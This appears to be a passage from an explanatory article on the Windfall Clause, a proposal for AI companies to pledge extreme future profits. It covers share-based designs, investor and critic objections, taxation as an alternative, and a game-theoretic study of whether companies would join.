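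Giving shares may also help a company compete for capital. Investors could avoid companies that owe part of their future profits to charity and back rivals instead. *B.2. “The Windfall Clause will shift investment to competitive non-signatory firms”* discusses a proposed solution, in which the company gives the recipients shares but can still issue investors new shares with a stronger claim on the profits. That would make fundraising easier, but it would also let the company weaken the promise later.

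Other critics doubt that the proposal would benefit the public even if companies complied. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* argues that it would mostly increase the power of the companies' managers. Some people would prefer governments to tax the profits and decide how to spend them. O'Keefe and colleagues accepted that taxes might be better overall, but thought it would be easier to persuade a few companies than a political majority. They also wanted the money to reach people in other countries, which national taxes rarely do.

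*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses a mathematical model of competing AI companies to test whether they would join such an agreement. In the model, companies often benefited from joining and rarely wanted to leave, even after learning how capable their rivals were. OpenAI's experience with its profit cap suggests that real companies may be more likely to back out.
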